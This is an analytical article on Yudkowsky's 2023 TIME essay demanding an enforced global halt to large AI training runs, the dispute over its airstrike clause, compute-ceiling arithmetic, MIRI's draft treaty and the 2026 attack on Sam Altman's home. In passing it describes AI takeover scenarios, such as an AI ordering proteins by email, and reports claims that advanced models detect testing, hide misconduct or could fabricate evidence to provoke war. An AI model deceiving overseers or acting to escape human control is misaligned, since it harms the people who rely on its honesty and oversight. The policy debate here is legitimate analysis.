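# Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME essay "Shut it all down" and the dispute over it

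## What the essay argued and what it asked for

On 29 March 2023, TIME published Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, which called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on training the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky argued that, under conditions like those at the time, the first AI much smarter than people would kill everyone on Earth. A short passage asked governments to be ready to enforce the ban with airstrikes. That passage caused an uproar in the following days, and people have argued over it since, both after an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026 and in a debate among strategists about whether states should deter each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

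At the time, Yudkowsky led research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. He had worked since 2001 on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. TIME's author page, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, describes him as a founder of the field.

The problem is hard partly because of how developers make these systems. As Yudkowsky explains in a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), nobody designs a modern AI part by part. Programmers write a fairly short piece of code that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers inside the model until it starts to talk like a person. Companies carry out this computation, called a training run, on GPU clusters, which are large groups of linked specialised chips. Researchers measure a run's size in operations (single additions or multiplications), and the largest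 recent runs took more than 10²⁵. Companies end up with a working system but cannot tell from its numbers why it behaves as it does.

In mid-March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on the market. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which asked all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for the halt to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules. The signatories did not ask for a stop to AI development in general, and looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which society would enjoy the systems it already had. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories in its report on Yudkowsky's essay, among them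 Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak; the total later passed 31,000. The institute's page is dated 22 March, but Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* puts the signing on 29 March, and Yudkowsky, in TIME that day, described the letter as "published today".

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. He wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected those who had stepped forward, but that the letter was "understating the seriousness of the situation and asking for too little". He later wrote in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that TIME gave him one day to write his answer, because after that it would no longer be topical. The resulting essay is a short polemic that gives several of its premises a sentence or two, so readers have to separate what Yudkowsky argues from what he simply states.

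### The argument

The pause letter had warned about AI with "human-competitive" intelligence. In Yudkowsky's view, the danger begins when AI becomes smarter than people, and nobody can calculate in advance which level of capability is fatal, so a lab might cross it without noticing. He doesn't argue for this claim, but the letter's signatories hardly needed an argument, since they had just agreed that no one, "not even their creators", could understand, predict or reliably control the new systems.

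He then claims that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, or about sentient life at all, though he grants that it could be done in principle. As evidence he points to the opacity of the "giant inscrutable arrays" of numbers, using consciousness as an example. He says that the danger does not depend on whether an AI is conscious, but that developers could not tell if it were, and that people so unsure of what they are making should stop. His account of the state of knowledge has held up well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, still cites "our uncertainties about alignment" as a reason to keep AI from improving itself without human oversight.

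The essay then quickly concludes that humanity would go extinct. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that does not care about people would not need to hate them to kill them, because they are made of atoms "it can use for something else". He compares humans fighting such an AI to a ten-year-old playing chess against the program Stockfish 15 and to the 11th century fighting the 21st. He also argues that an AI confined to the internet could build things in the physical world by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that already make proteins to order. These arguments concern who would win a conflict, while the claim that there would be one depends on the premise that the AI does not care about people.

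That premise is the weakest step. The essay moves from "we do not know how to make an AI care" to the claim that an uncaring AI is the most likely outcome, without giving a reason. Not knowing how to guarantee a result is different from knowing it won't happen. Companies train language models on human writing and then reward them for answers that people approve of, and the resulting models mostly follow instructions and refuse many harmful requests. This behavior may be shallow, but it is some evidence, and it fits a future in which a smarter system cares about people imperfectly at least as well as one in which it does not care at all. On this objection, ignorance about alignment should lead us to consider a wide range of outcomes possible, including extinction, whereas Yudkowsky calls extinction "the obvious thing that would happen".

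His 2026 essay offers material for a reply. He writes that some methods that seem to work on weaker systems will fail on much stronger ones, and that the latest AIs usually know when someone is testing them and may hide their misconduct. This is a good reason to distrust an AI's good behaviour, but it does not show that death is close to certain, and the size of the probability matters for what the TIME essay demands. Many people would stop large training runs over a one-in-ten chance of extinction. Whether to risk a nuclear war to stop one depends on how likely the run is to kill everyone and how likely a strike against it is to start the war, and the TIME essay gives neither probability.

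The claim that humanity gets no second try is better argued. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but if a failure kills everyone, nobody is left to learn. That much is nearly true by definition. A critic can still dispute the assumption that builders won't first have a smaller, survivable failure that teaches them what they need to know. In 2026 Yudkowsky wrote more cautiously that builders "don't necessarily get unlimited retries".

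The essay bases its estimate of how long safety work would take on how long AI took to develop. It took more than 60 years to get from the first idea of artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023, and the essay says that making a superhuman system safe enough not to kill everyone "could very reasonably take at least half that long", or about thirty years. Nothing ties the one duration to the other, so the figure is a guess. But even if it is about ten times too high, the letter's six months would be far too short.

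Yudkowsky dismisses the labs' own plans in three sentences. He says that OpenAI intends to have some future AI "do our AI alignment homework" and that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, has no plan at all. He thinks hearing this should be enough to make a sensible person panic, so he does not spell out his objection. The objection is that the plan is circular, because people would have to trust an AI to work out how to make AI trustworthy before anyone had solved that problem. He does not consider the labs' natural answer, which is that a weaker system, checked by humans, could do much of the research before anyone built a dangerous one.

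Yudkowsky wants governments to act on this forecast because of the incentives researchers face. He says many of them expect a catastrophe, and admit it more readily in private, but keep working because they believe others would carry on if they quit. No single lab can escape that position, so he asks "the rest of humanity" to step in. He uses two vignettes to show how far the public and private moods had diverged. In one, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gloats about making Google dance. In the other, Yudkowsky's partner writes to him about a child's first lost tooth, and they grieve because they do not expect the child to grow up.

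### The demands

In the order in which the essay gives them, Yudkowsky asked for:

1. A moratorium on new large training runs that is "indefinite and worldwide", with no exception for governments or militaries. If the United States goes first, China has to see that it is not seeking an advantage.
2. Perhaps one exemption, for AI that developers train solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet and not to the point where it starts talking or planning. Yudkowsky would drop this at once if it complicated matters.
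3. The closure of all large GPU clusters and an end to all large training runs.
4. A compute ceiling, meaning a legal limit on how much computation anyone may use to train one AI system, which moves downward over the years.
5. Immediate agreements between countries, so that the banned work does not move abroad.
6. Tracking of all GPUs sold.
7. Enforcement by military force if necessary.

The enforcement clause comes last and takes up only a few lines. Yudkowsky writes that if intelligence shows a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, governments should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". A rogue datacenter here is one that trains AI in breach of the ban, even in a country that never joined it. In the next paragraph, on diplomacy, he writes that states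 should make explicit that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that allied nuclear powers are "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs. Within two days he explained that he meant conventional strikes by states, and that the nuclear risk was that the other side would respond with nuclear weapons.

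Yudkowsky's proposal went much further than the pause letter. The letter asked companies to pause for six months and left enforcement up to governments. Yudkowsky asked states for a shutdown with no end date and described what they would have to do to make a holdout comply. In a note of 31 March, he wrote that he did not expect anyone to adopt the policy in real life.

The list is severe, but it does not specify how large a training run must be to count as "large". That omission is forgivable in a magazine piece, but any law would need a number, and that number would soon be out of date.

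### Why the ceiling has to fall

Yudkowsky wrote that the ceiling on training computation has to fall to "compensate for more efficient training algorithms". Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same result with less computation, so a fixed limit would permit more capable systems every year.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability. They used scores from 38 standard tests to place 179 models on a single capability scale, and modeled capability C as C = k log F + b, where F is the number of operations in the training run, k measures how much capability extra computation adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Their central values of 0.297 for Δb and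 0.168 for k give a factor of about six.

Suppose a treaty sets the ceiling at 10²⁵ operations because its drafters judge anything above that to be dangerous. The computation needed for the same capability falls sixfold each year, to about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations after one year, 2.8 × 10²³ after two, and 4.6 × 10²² after three. If the ceiling doesn't change, after three years a developer can lawfully build what would have taken 2.2 × 10²⁷ operations at the start, which is 216 times the ceiling.

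The effect on policing is easier to see by counting chips. An advanced AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 can sustain roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, so a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 3,200 chips working for 90 days. Inspectors have a good chance of finding a cluster of that size. The table shows what the same capability would take three years later at different rates of progress.

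| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after three years | Hardware needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (low end for Ho and colleagues) | 10²⁵ | 3,200 chips for 90 days |
| Threefold (an earlier estimate, from 2024) | 3.7 × 10²³ | 120 chips for 90 days |
| Sixfold (central estimate of Ho and colleagues) | 4.6 × 10²² | 15 chips for 90 days |
| Fiftyfold (high end for Ho and colleagues) | 8 × 10¹⁹ | one chip for about two days |

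The rows differ widely, and the evidence does little to narrow the range. Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate k for only three families of models, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, and their estimates differed from one family to another. But even at the threefold rate, the hardware needed shrinks from a warehouse to a few racks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses that older figure and concludes that inspectors would have to watch a growing amount of hardware, or start by watching a great deal of it.

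A ban might also slow the algorithmic progress that undermines it. An earlier estimate held that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce that gain by removing individual innovations from small models. At small scale they could account for less than a hundredfold improvement. Most of the rest came from methods that help only in large runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 8 times as efficient as its predecessor at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. If that pattern holds, developers who must stay under a low ceiling will gain much less than sixfold a year, and the ceiling can come down more slowly. The experiments used very small models, though, and the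 conclusion about large ones is an extrapolation. Past gains may also understate what small runs could achieve, because researchers with access to huge clusters had little reason to look for tricks that help them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that under a lasting limit on computation, researchers would start looking for such tricks and make ever better use of small runs.

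Meanwhile, the starting point has turned out to be lower than outsiders thought. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported Kaplan's disclosure in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of them had advanced the state of the art. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations can miss capable models, and that the company has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June.

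On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying computation. Vladimir Nesov replied that it described only "most" models, so the strongest ones could have used more, and that the important question is how much computation the dangerous capabilities need. Both points are fair. On the H100 figures above, a run of 10²⁶ operations still takes some 32,000 chips for 90 days, which would be hard to hide. So in 2026, a ban enforced by monitoring large clusters could still catch a frontier run, provided the legal limit was well below 10²⁶ operations.

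Closing the large clusters might not be enough for long. If the yearly gain is sixfold, the 32,000 chips needed would fall to about 150 by the end of 2029, few enough to fit in an ordinary server room. The closures would still buy time, perhaps a good deal of it, as the findings of Gundlach and colleagues suggest, but enforcement would gradually come to depend on the sixth demand on Yudkowsky's list, tracking every chip. His later proposals lean towards this kind of control. In 2026 he described MIRI's draft treaty as gathering all the expensive specialised chips into a limited number of datacenters and allowing their use only under international supervision.

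## The 2023 uproar: was it a call for violence or nuclear war?

A reporter quoted the essay at the White House press briefing on 30 March 2023, within a day of its publication. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identified him as its White House correspondent, Peter Doocy, and the expert he quoted as Yudkowsky. Doocy first asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the government would regulate AI as the signatories of the pause letter wanted. She referred him to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles from October 2022. He then quoted an expert from MIRI as saying that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The official transcript, the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023),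 records laughter. Doocy continued, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Jean-Pierre mentioned a "comprehensive process" five times and ended by thanking him "for the drama". The next reporter moved to "a little more serious topic", Russia's detention of an American journalist.

Doocy did not bring up airstrikes, but they quickly became the main subject in the press and on Twitter (now X). VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* opened by claiming that Yudkowsky wanted countries to use the threat of nuclear war against AI research. Futurism reported that he wanted to end AI "militantly", but said his view "may be worth a listen". In *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, published the following week, Mike Solana, founder of the newsletter Pirate Wires, called the essay "memetic warfare" that moved the debate towards violence.

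All three quoted parts of the enforcement clause accurately. Their paraphrases changed it.

| Paraphrase | The essay's words | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| VICE: "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology" | "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" | The risk that the other side retaliates became a threat to attack with nuclear weapons |
| VICE's headline: nuclear war "preferable to developing advanced AI" | Preventing extinction is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange" | "Advanced AI" replaced extinction |
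| Futurism: "'just shut it all down,' by any means necessary" | "just shut it all down" | The last four words are Futurism's; Yudkowsky was explaining when he would give up his exemption for biology |
| Solana: "airstrike any country that attempts to build new GPU clusters" | "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" | The target grew from a building to a country, and a last resort became the standard response |

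VICE's headline is the most defensible of the four. Yudkowsky did consider nuclear war less bad than the extinction he expects superintelligence to cause. But readers who don't know he expects extinction will take the headline to mean that he would rather have a nuclear war than a better chatbot, which is roughly how Solana put it. The claim about threatening to "nuke" countries is wrong. "Bomb the datacenters" is a milder distortion, because it mentions the airstrike but omits the international agreement that the airstrike is supposed to enforce. Business Insider reported the clause briefly without distorting it by quoting the whole airstrike sentence, including its condition that a country outside the agreement is building a cluster.

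### Violence and lawful force

Yudkowsky answered the charge of violence on Twitter on 30 March, in a post that he later added to copies of the TIME essay. He wrote that George Orwell and Robert Heinlein had taught him to admit that politics rests on force. Orwell had objected to euphemisms that win support for brutal policies by hiding their consequences. Heinlein, the science-fiction writer, had thought it beneath a citizen to feel morally superior to the police officers and soldiers who defend the law with guns. Yudkowsky wrote that people who break a law go to jail, and guards may shoot those who try to escape. An effective treaty, he wrote, may mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. He said he had stated these consequences so that honest opponents could argue that they were too severe.

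Yudkowsky then distinguished lawful force, which states use under published rules, from violence by individuals. His example was a city councillor who enforces zoning rules that stop people from building homes. He thinks such rules are wrong and accepts that the state ultimately enforces them with guns. He still opposes shooting the councillor, and says it would be "a misuse of language" for the killer to plead that the councillor had been violent first. He had already drawn this distinction in February 2023, weeks before the essay, when he wrote that people in his field never advocate violence and explained that he meant individuals initiating force. In the same post, he said he would support an international ban on large training runs, and accepted military force in principle against laboratories that work on enhanced pathogens.

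The obvious objection is that a bomb kills the people in a building no matter who drops it. Yudkowsky largely concedes this, writing that lawful force can be wrong and unlawful force right, and that threatening force without having to use it is "not very morally distinct" from using it. By his own account, then, a government that threatens a strike has to be able to justify carrying it out. This weakens the reply, made by many of his defenders, that he had asked only for a willingness to strike.

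Whether the essay was a "call for violence" depends partly on what the phrase means. In ordinary usage it suggests urging people to commit crimes, which the essay doesn't do. But calling for a war plainly means calling for people to be killed, and a conditional call for an act of war is closer to that than to a call for a new tax. Yudkowsky's comparison with domestic law makes the proposal sound more routine than it is. Most treaties don't rest on the threat of bombing. When one party cheats, the others usually stop complying or impose sanctions.

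Solana instead questioned the sincerity of people who predict extinction, comparing them with opponents of abortion who call it murder. He wrote that anyone who believed a factory down the road was killing newborn babies would be planting pipe bombs. He concluded that people who say such things and stay peaceful can't really mean them. He added that plenty of unstable people are looking for a reason to act, and ended with the warning, "You're going to get someone killed."

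The first half of this argument is weak. Plenty of people believe that a war is slaughtering innocents and campaign to end it without attacking the generals, because they think private violence is wrong, useless, or both. The second half is harder to dismiss because it depends on who reads the essay, not on what Yudkowsky believes, and a reader may ignore his careful distinction between states and individuals. Yudkowsky answered that his accusers were adding to the danger. He suggested that people who keep hearing that asking for a treaty is already violence may come to see less difference between a treaty and a terrorist attack. Both sides were making predictions in 2023, and neither offered evidence. Yudkowsky returned to the distinction between states and individuals at much greater length in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

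Yudkowsky also gave his critics more to criticize by answering hypothetical questions on Twitter about what his beliefs would justify. He joked that he would lose his magic powers if he ever failed to answer an absurd question honestly. One writer who had defended the essay thought at least two of his answers were both wrong and unwise to give.

### The nuclear charge

On 31 March, Yudkowsky replied to those who said the TIME essay proposed nuclear strikes. He said he had meant conventional strikes, even on a country that threatened nuclear retaliation. He added that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him, and that he saw no reason to discard it to add "first use of GPU farms" to the list of forbidden acts.

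Yudkowsky used an example to defend stating the threat openly. In it, Britain, the United States and China come to believe that large training runs could kill everyone, and Russia starts to build a large GPU cluster. Russia promises to answer any attack with nuclear weapons and assumes this will deter the others. But the allies fear the cluster more than the retaliation, so they bomb it. A nuclear war follows because Russia misjudged what the allies would do, and an early, explicit warning might have prevented it. The argument holds whether or not the cluster is really dangerous, as long as the allies believe it is and will act on that belief. Yudkowsky overreaches when he adds that unclear warnings of this kind are how both world wars started, but the logic is standard in nuclear strategy.

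The essay supports his account of what he meant. His claim that the meaning was obvious to anyone not misled by others is less convincing. Some regular LessWrong readers, who were hardly hostile, seem to have independently read the passage as a nuclear threat. The sentence about what "allied nuclear countries" should be willing to do brings their own weapons to mind and doesn't specify who would fire first. The words "conventional" and "retaliation" appear nowhere in the passage, and one more clause would have prevented the worst misreadings.

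Some people who agreed with the proposal would have gone further and removed the two most quoted sentences, on the airstrike and on nuclear exchange, while keeping the demand for an international ban. Yudkowsky's defenders usually say that boldness won the essay attention a cautious version would never have had, including Doocy's question at the White House. The transcript doesn't support this, because Doocy quoted the prediction that everyone would die and the call for an indefinite pause, both of which would have stayed in.

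Nobody measured how the essay affected ordinary readers, but one sympathetic reader showed it to four friends with no connection to the field. The first found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but thought that if experts were this worried, developers should slow down drastically. The second also wanted safeguards, and found the essay overwrought and its argument missing steps. This evidence is anecdotal, and the friends were probably kinder to the essay than strangers would have been, because a friend had recommended it.

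### Countries that never signed

Yudkowsky conceded the most on the third charge, that he wanted to impose a treaty on countries that had not joined it. He accepted that most international agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and that it is "extraordinary" for an alliance to declare in advance that it will strike a non-signatory. But he argued that this was necessary because a single country could defeat the ban by refusing to join, unless a coalition was ready to act against holdouts.

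This concession weakens his answer on violence. A coalition that bombed a non-signatory would be enforcing a treaty that does not bind that state, unlike a government policing its own citizens under laws that bind them. The strike would be lawful only in the sense that the coalition had published its rules beforehand. The United Nations Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence against an armed attack, or with the Security Council's authorisation. The coalition would have to argue that a training run counts as an armed attack, or win a vote in the Council, where Russia, the holdout in Yudkowsky's example, has a veto.

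Critics who shared Yudkowsky's fear of AI pointed out that the essay's rule might be enforced against a country like Uganda. If Uganda built a cluster to look for a cure for a disease that was killing its people, countries with which it had no agreement could order it to stop, and bomb the cluster if it refused. Only the essay's tentative exemption for biology might protect it.

He cited Israel's June 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, as a precedent. Without it, he wrote, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The case fits his proposal less well than he suggests. Iraq had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, while Israel was outside the treaty, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Scholars also disagree about whether the strike worked. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who has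 studied Iraq's nuclear programme in detail, argues that it forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also prompted Saddam Hussein to begin a secret and more determined weapons programme. If AI developers reacted in the same way, a strike would delay them but make the next datacenter harder to find.

Israel's bombings of Osirak and, in 2007, of a suspected Syrian reactor do show that a country can destroy a dangerous facility on foreign soil without starting a major war. But neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons, and the argument in 2023 was about countries that do. VICE noted that the United States had just shot down a Chinese balloon over its territory, and found it hard to imagine a mild American response to the bombing of a datacenter in San Antonio.

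The economist Tyler Cowen also reasoned from nuclear weapons, and he opposed a global halt. In Marginal Revolution's *The Nuclear Non-proliferation Treaty and existential AGI risk* (2023), which does not mention Yudkowsky's essay, he wrote that the treaty works largely because the United States has a strong military, many nuclear weapons and effective control of SWIFT, the network that banks use for international payments. He therefore wanted the United States to take the lead in AI and then impose tolerable rules on everyone else. He argued that greater danger strengthens the case for this approach, and that anyone who prefers a worldwide agreement to stop has to show that it would manage the risk better. He supported a six-month pause "for China. Yemen too."

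Cowen and Yudkowsky agree that powerful states would have to coerce weaker ones, but they disagree about whether winning the race makes anyone safer. Cowen's plan requires the leading country to control what it builds, and Yudkowsky had called superintelligence a technology that "can have no true owner". If Yudkowsky is right, an American lead only determines which country builds the fatal system. But Cowen has a point that expertise in AI doesn't help much in predicting whether a coalition would hold together or how a nuclear power would respond to an ultimatum, since these are questions about states.

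### When would a strike be worth the risk?

Much of the disagreement among people who took the danger seriously was about how likely it was. One of them wrote that the plan made sense for somebody who put the chance of extinction above 99%, but was "absolutely insane" for somebody who put it below 20%. A commenter on a LessWrong copy of the TIME essay objected that a ban would delay life-extending medicine, causing hundreds of millions or even billions of avoidable deaths. Another replied that the issue was ultimately one of probability.

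A simple calculation shows how the probabilities interact. Let p be the chance that a datacenter, if left alone, kills everyone, and s the chance that a strike prevents this. Let q be the chance of nuclear war that the strike adds, and f the harm of that war as a share of the harm of extinction. If extinction counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss from leaving the datacenter alone is p. The expected loss from striking is p(1 − s) + qf, because the strike may fail and may also start a war. Striking is therefore better when

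p × s > q × f

With the invented figures s = 0.8, q = 0.2 and f = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.10. For someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, with p = 0.95, the left-hand side is 0.76 and the strike is clearly worth the risk. With p = 0.01, it is 0.008, and the strike does more than twelve times as much expected harm as it prevents. The two sides are equal at p = 0.125, so on these figures a person could be far less certain than Yudkowsky and still favour a strike.

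The balance point moves a long way when the other figures change. All the values below are invented too.

| Case | s | q | f | Strike is better if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| The country rebuilds underground | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The country has nuclear weapons and is likely to use them | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Most of the loss in extinction is the loss of future generations | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |

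The change in the last row is moral, so two people who agree on every fact about a datacenter can still disagree about bombing it. Someone who counts only people alive today might set f at 0.5 for a war that kills half of them. If they also count everyone who could be born later, they will set it much lower, because humanity can recover from a war that leaves survivors but not from extinction.

The value of p is also easy to get wrong. It stands for the danger from one particular datacenter, which may be far smaller than the danger from AI as a whole. And it has to allow for bad intelligence, as in 2003, when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist. If half the clusters that spies report turn out to be harmless, p is halved. Some critics added that an AI with hostile aims could fabricate evidence of a secret cluster to get humans to start the war.

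The formula describes a single strike, but Yudkowsky wanted a ban that might last for decades. If each strike carries a 20% chance of nuclear war and the chances are independent, five strikes together carry a chance of about 67%. His supporters would reply that the threat is meant to make strikes unnecessary. If nearly every holdout gives way, the coalition would rarely have to take the risk.

The strongest objection from people who shared his worry was that a nuclear power would not give in to an ultimatum. They asked readers to imagine the reverse case, in which Xi Jinping becomes convinced that AI threatens humanity and tells the United States to dismantle OpenAI within six months or see its datacenters in Silicon Valley bombed. The critics put the chance that Washington would comply at under 1%. It would suspect a bluff and expect further ultimatums if it gave in to the first. It would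 probably hide its datacenters and speed up its research, with less attention to safety. When the deadline came, China could back down and lose its credibility, or attack and risk a nuclear war.

A broad coalition would be harder to defy than one rival, and it could offer the holdout something in return for stopping. If most governments feared AI enough to risk a nuclear war over it, they could first cut off the holdout's supply of chips, restrict its internet access and spend enormous sums on alignment research. The formula leaves out these options because it compares a strike only with doing nothing. It also uses a single value of p, though the two sides would have very different ones. A government that goes on building in the face of a credible threat presumably thinks the danger is small, so the coalition would have to persuade it either that the danger is larger or that the strike would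 really happen.

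## The draft treaty and the charge of incitement after the 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, expanded the essay's argument into a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list, according to MIRI. *More Was Possible*, a critical review in Asterisk, summarized the book's worldview as "Our only hope is not to try." Yudkowsky and Soares proposed making it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, or to publish research into more powerful AI methods. They kept the essay's provision for destroying datacenters but added steps before it. Other powers should first ask a country not to build its datacenter, then warn that they will have to destroy it, and only then do so by sabotage, cyberattack or conventional airstrike. The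 2023 essay had not specified that airstrikes would be conventional, an omission that caused much controversy.

Two months later, MIRI's policy researchers turned the demand into a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposed a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would delay the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely, which might take decades.

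Scher and colleagues rely on a weaker claim than Yudkowsky did in the essay, because they consider even a one-in-ten chance of extinction unacceptable. That is a good reason to limit training but a weaker reason to bomb a nuclear power. In the calculation above, which starts from invented figures, a strike was worth the risk only if a single datacenter had more than a one-in-eight chance of killing everyone. Scher and colleagues also admit that a halt would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, cost industry money and open some routes to authoritarian rule, though they think the present course is worse on that last point.

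### Limits and inspections

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the numbers that the essay left out. Developers could train freely with up to 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would need approval and would have to show inspectors their code and data. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or use more than 10²³ to train an existing model further. GPT-4, which the pause letter had accepted, took more than 10²⁵ operations, so the ban would start at less than a tenth of that.

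The draft treaty would require owners of clusters larger than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to move them into monitored facilities. At the H100 speed given earlier, 16 hidden chips would pass the monitoring threshold in 18 days but would need almost five years to reach the prohibited one. A small violation would therefore achieve little with today's methods, but better algorithms could make small clusters dangerous. If algorithmic efficiency rose sixfold each year, after three years 15 chips could match a 10²⁵-FLOP run while staying just under the cluster limit.

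This is presumably why the draft, unlike the essay, also restricts research. Governments would ban or supervise work on much more efficient training, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips. MIRI's precedents include the American "born secret" doctrine of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is classified from the moment it exists. Research is much harder to police than data centers, and inspectors would depend on interviews and whistleblowers.

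Intelligence agencies and police would have more evidence for finding existing chips, including sales records, power consumption and tips. Monitors would watch the few factories that make new ones. A new international body would track chips, check what they are computing and pause any run it found alarming. It could also lower the thresholds as training methods improved, which would make it responsible for the falling ceiling on computing power that the essay called for. Both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each monitored run on site, and either country could demand an inspection at short notice.

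An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern all this by unanimous decision. As MIRI describes it, either country could apparently block a finding against itself, so each would have to rely on its own spies and the threat to resume training to protect itself against cheating by the other.

### What the draft does with the enforcement clause

The draft keeps military force as a last resort and attaches conditions that the essay lacked.

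| | The essay | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Existing clusters | Shut down all the large ones | Move them to monitored sites, where current models can keep running |
| Exemptions | Perhaps biology | Medicine, science, industrial automation and other narrow uses |
| What triggers force | A country outside the agreement builds a GPU cluster | Credible evidence that a state or group is trying to build superintelligence |
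| Steps before force | None listed | Sanctions, visa bans, an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in an emergency |
| Limits on a strike | None stated | Minimise harm to others, publish the reasons, stop when the project stops |
| Nuclear risk | Accept some | No counterpart in MIRI's summary |

The most important change is the trigger. Under the essay's wording, Uganda's cluster for medical research would have been a target as soon as construction began. Under the draft, the coalition would first need evidence of what Uganda was trying to build. That evidence may be hard to get, since Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how large a training run must be to be dangerous.

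Signatories would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by those that enforced the ban on non-signatories, but would not have to enforce it on them themselves. A signatory could leave with twelve months' notice, and the others could use that time to make sure it kept no means of building superintelligence. After leaving, it could face force like any other non-signatory.

None of this solves the legal problem Yudkowsky conceded in 2023, that a treaty does not bind countries that have not joined it. MIRI cites Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent for lawful military action, but Chapter VII leaves the decision to the Security Council. The draft lets signatories act and has the Executive Council review their actions afterward. David Abecassis, one of the draft's lead authors, presents the coalition as a defensive military alliance of former rivals against a common threat.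 That description is more candid than calling the action law enforcement, and it makes the case depend on whether a training run really is an attack on everyone else.

### The attack and the accusation

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, an attacker firebombed Altman's home in San Francisco. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of the attack and of threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside. They say he had written against AI companies and was carrying a list of AI executives. In June, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were looking for a woman who had phoned his hotel and might have helped him. By 8 July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), he faced state and federal charges, including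 attempted murder, to which he had pleaded not guilty. His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. A judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August.

The fullest account of the suspect's views comes from a hostile source, Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator. Tan writes in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* that the suspect held six "community roles" on the chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. By Tan's account, he told members in December 2025 that it was "time to actually act" and recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In January he called extinction "nearly certain" in a blog post. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and shares Yudkowsky's fears, describes a slighter connection. He says in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* that the suspect joined the server briefly, left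 a couple of dozen messages and found no agreement. Both accounts could be true, because a role on such a server can be a position of trust or just a label, and Tan doesn't say which these were.

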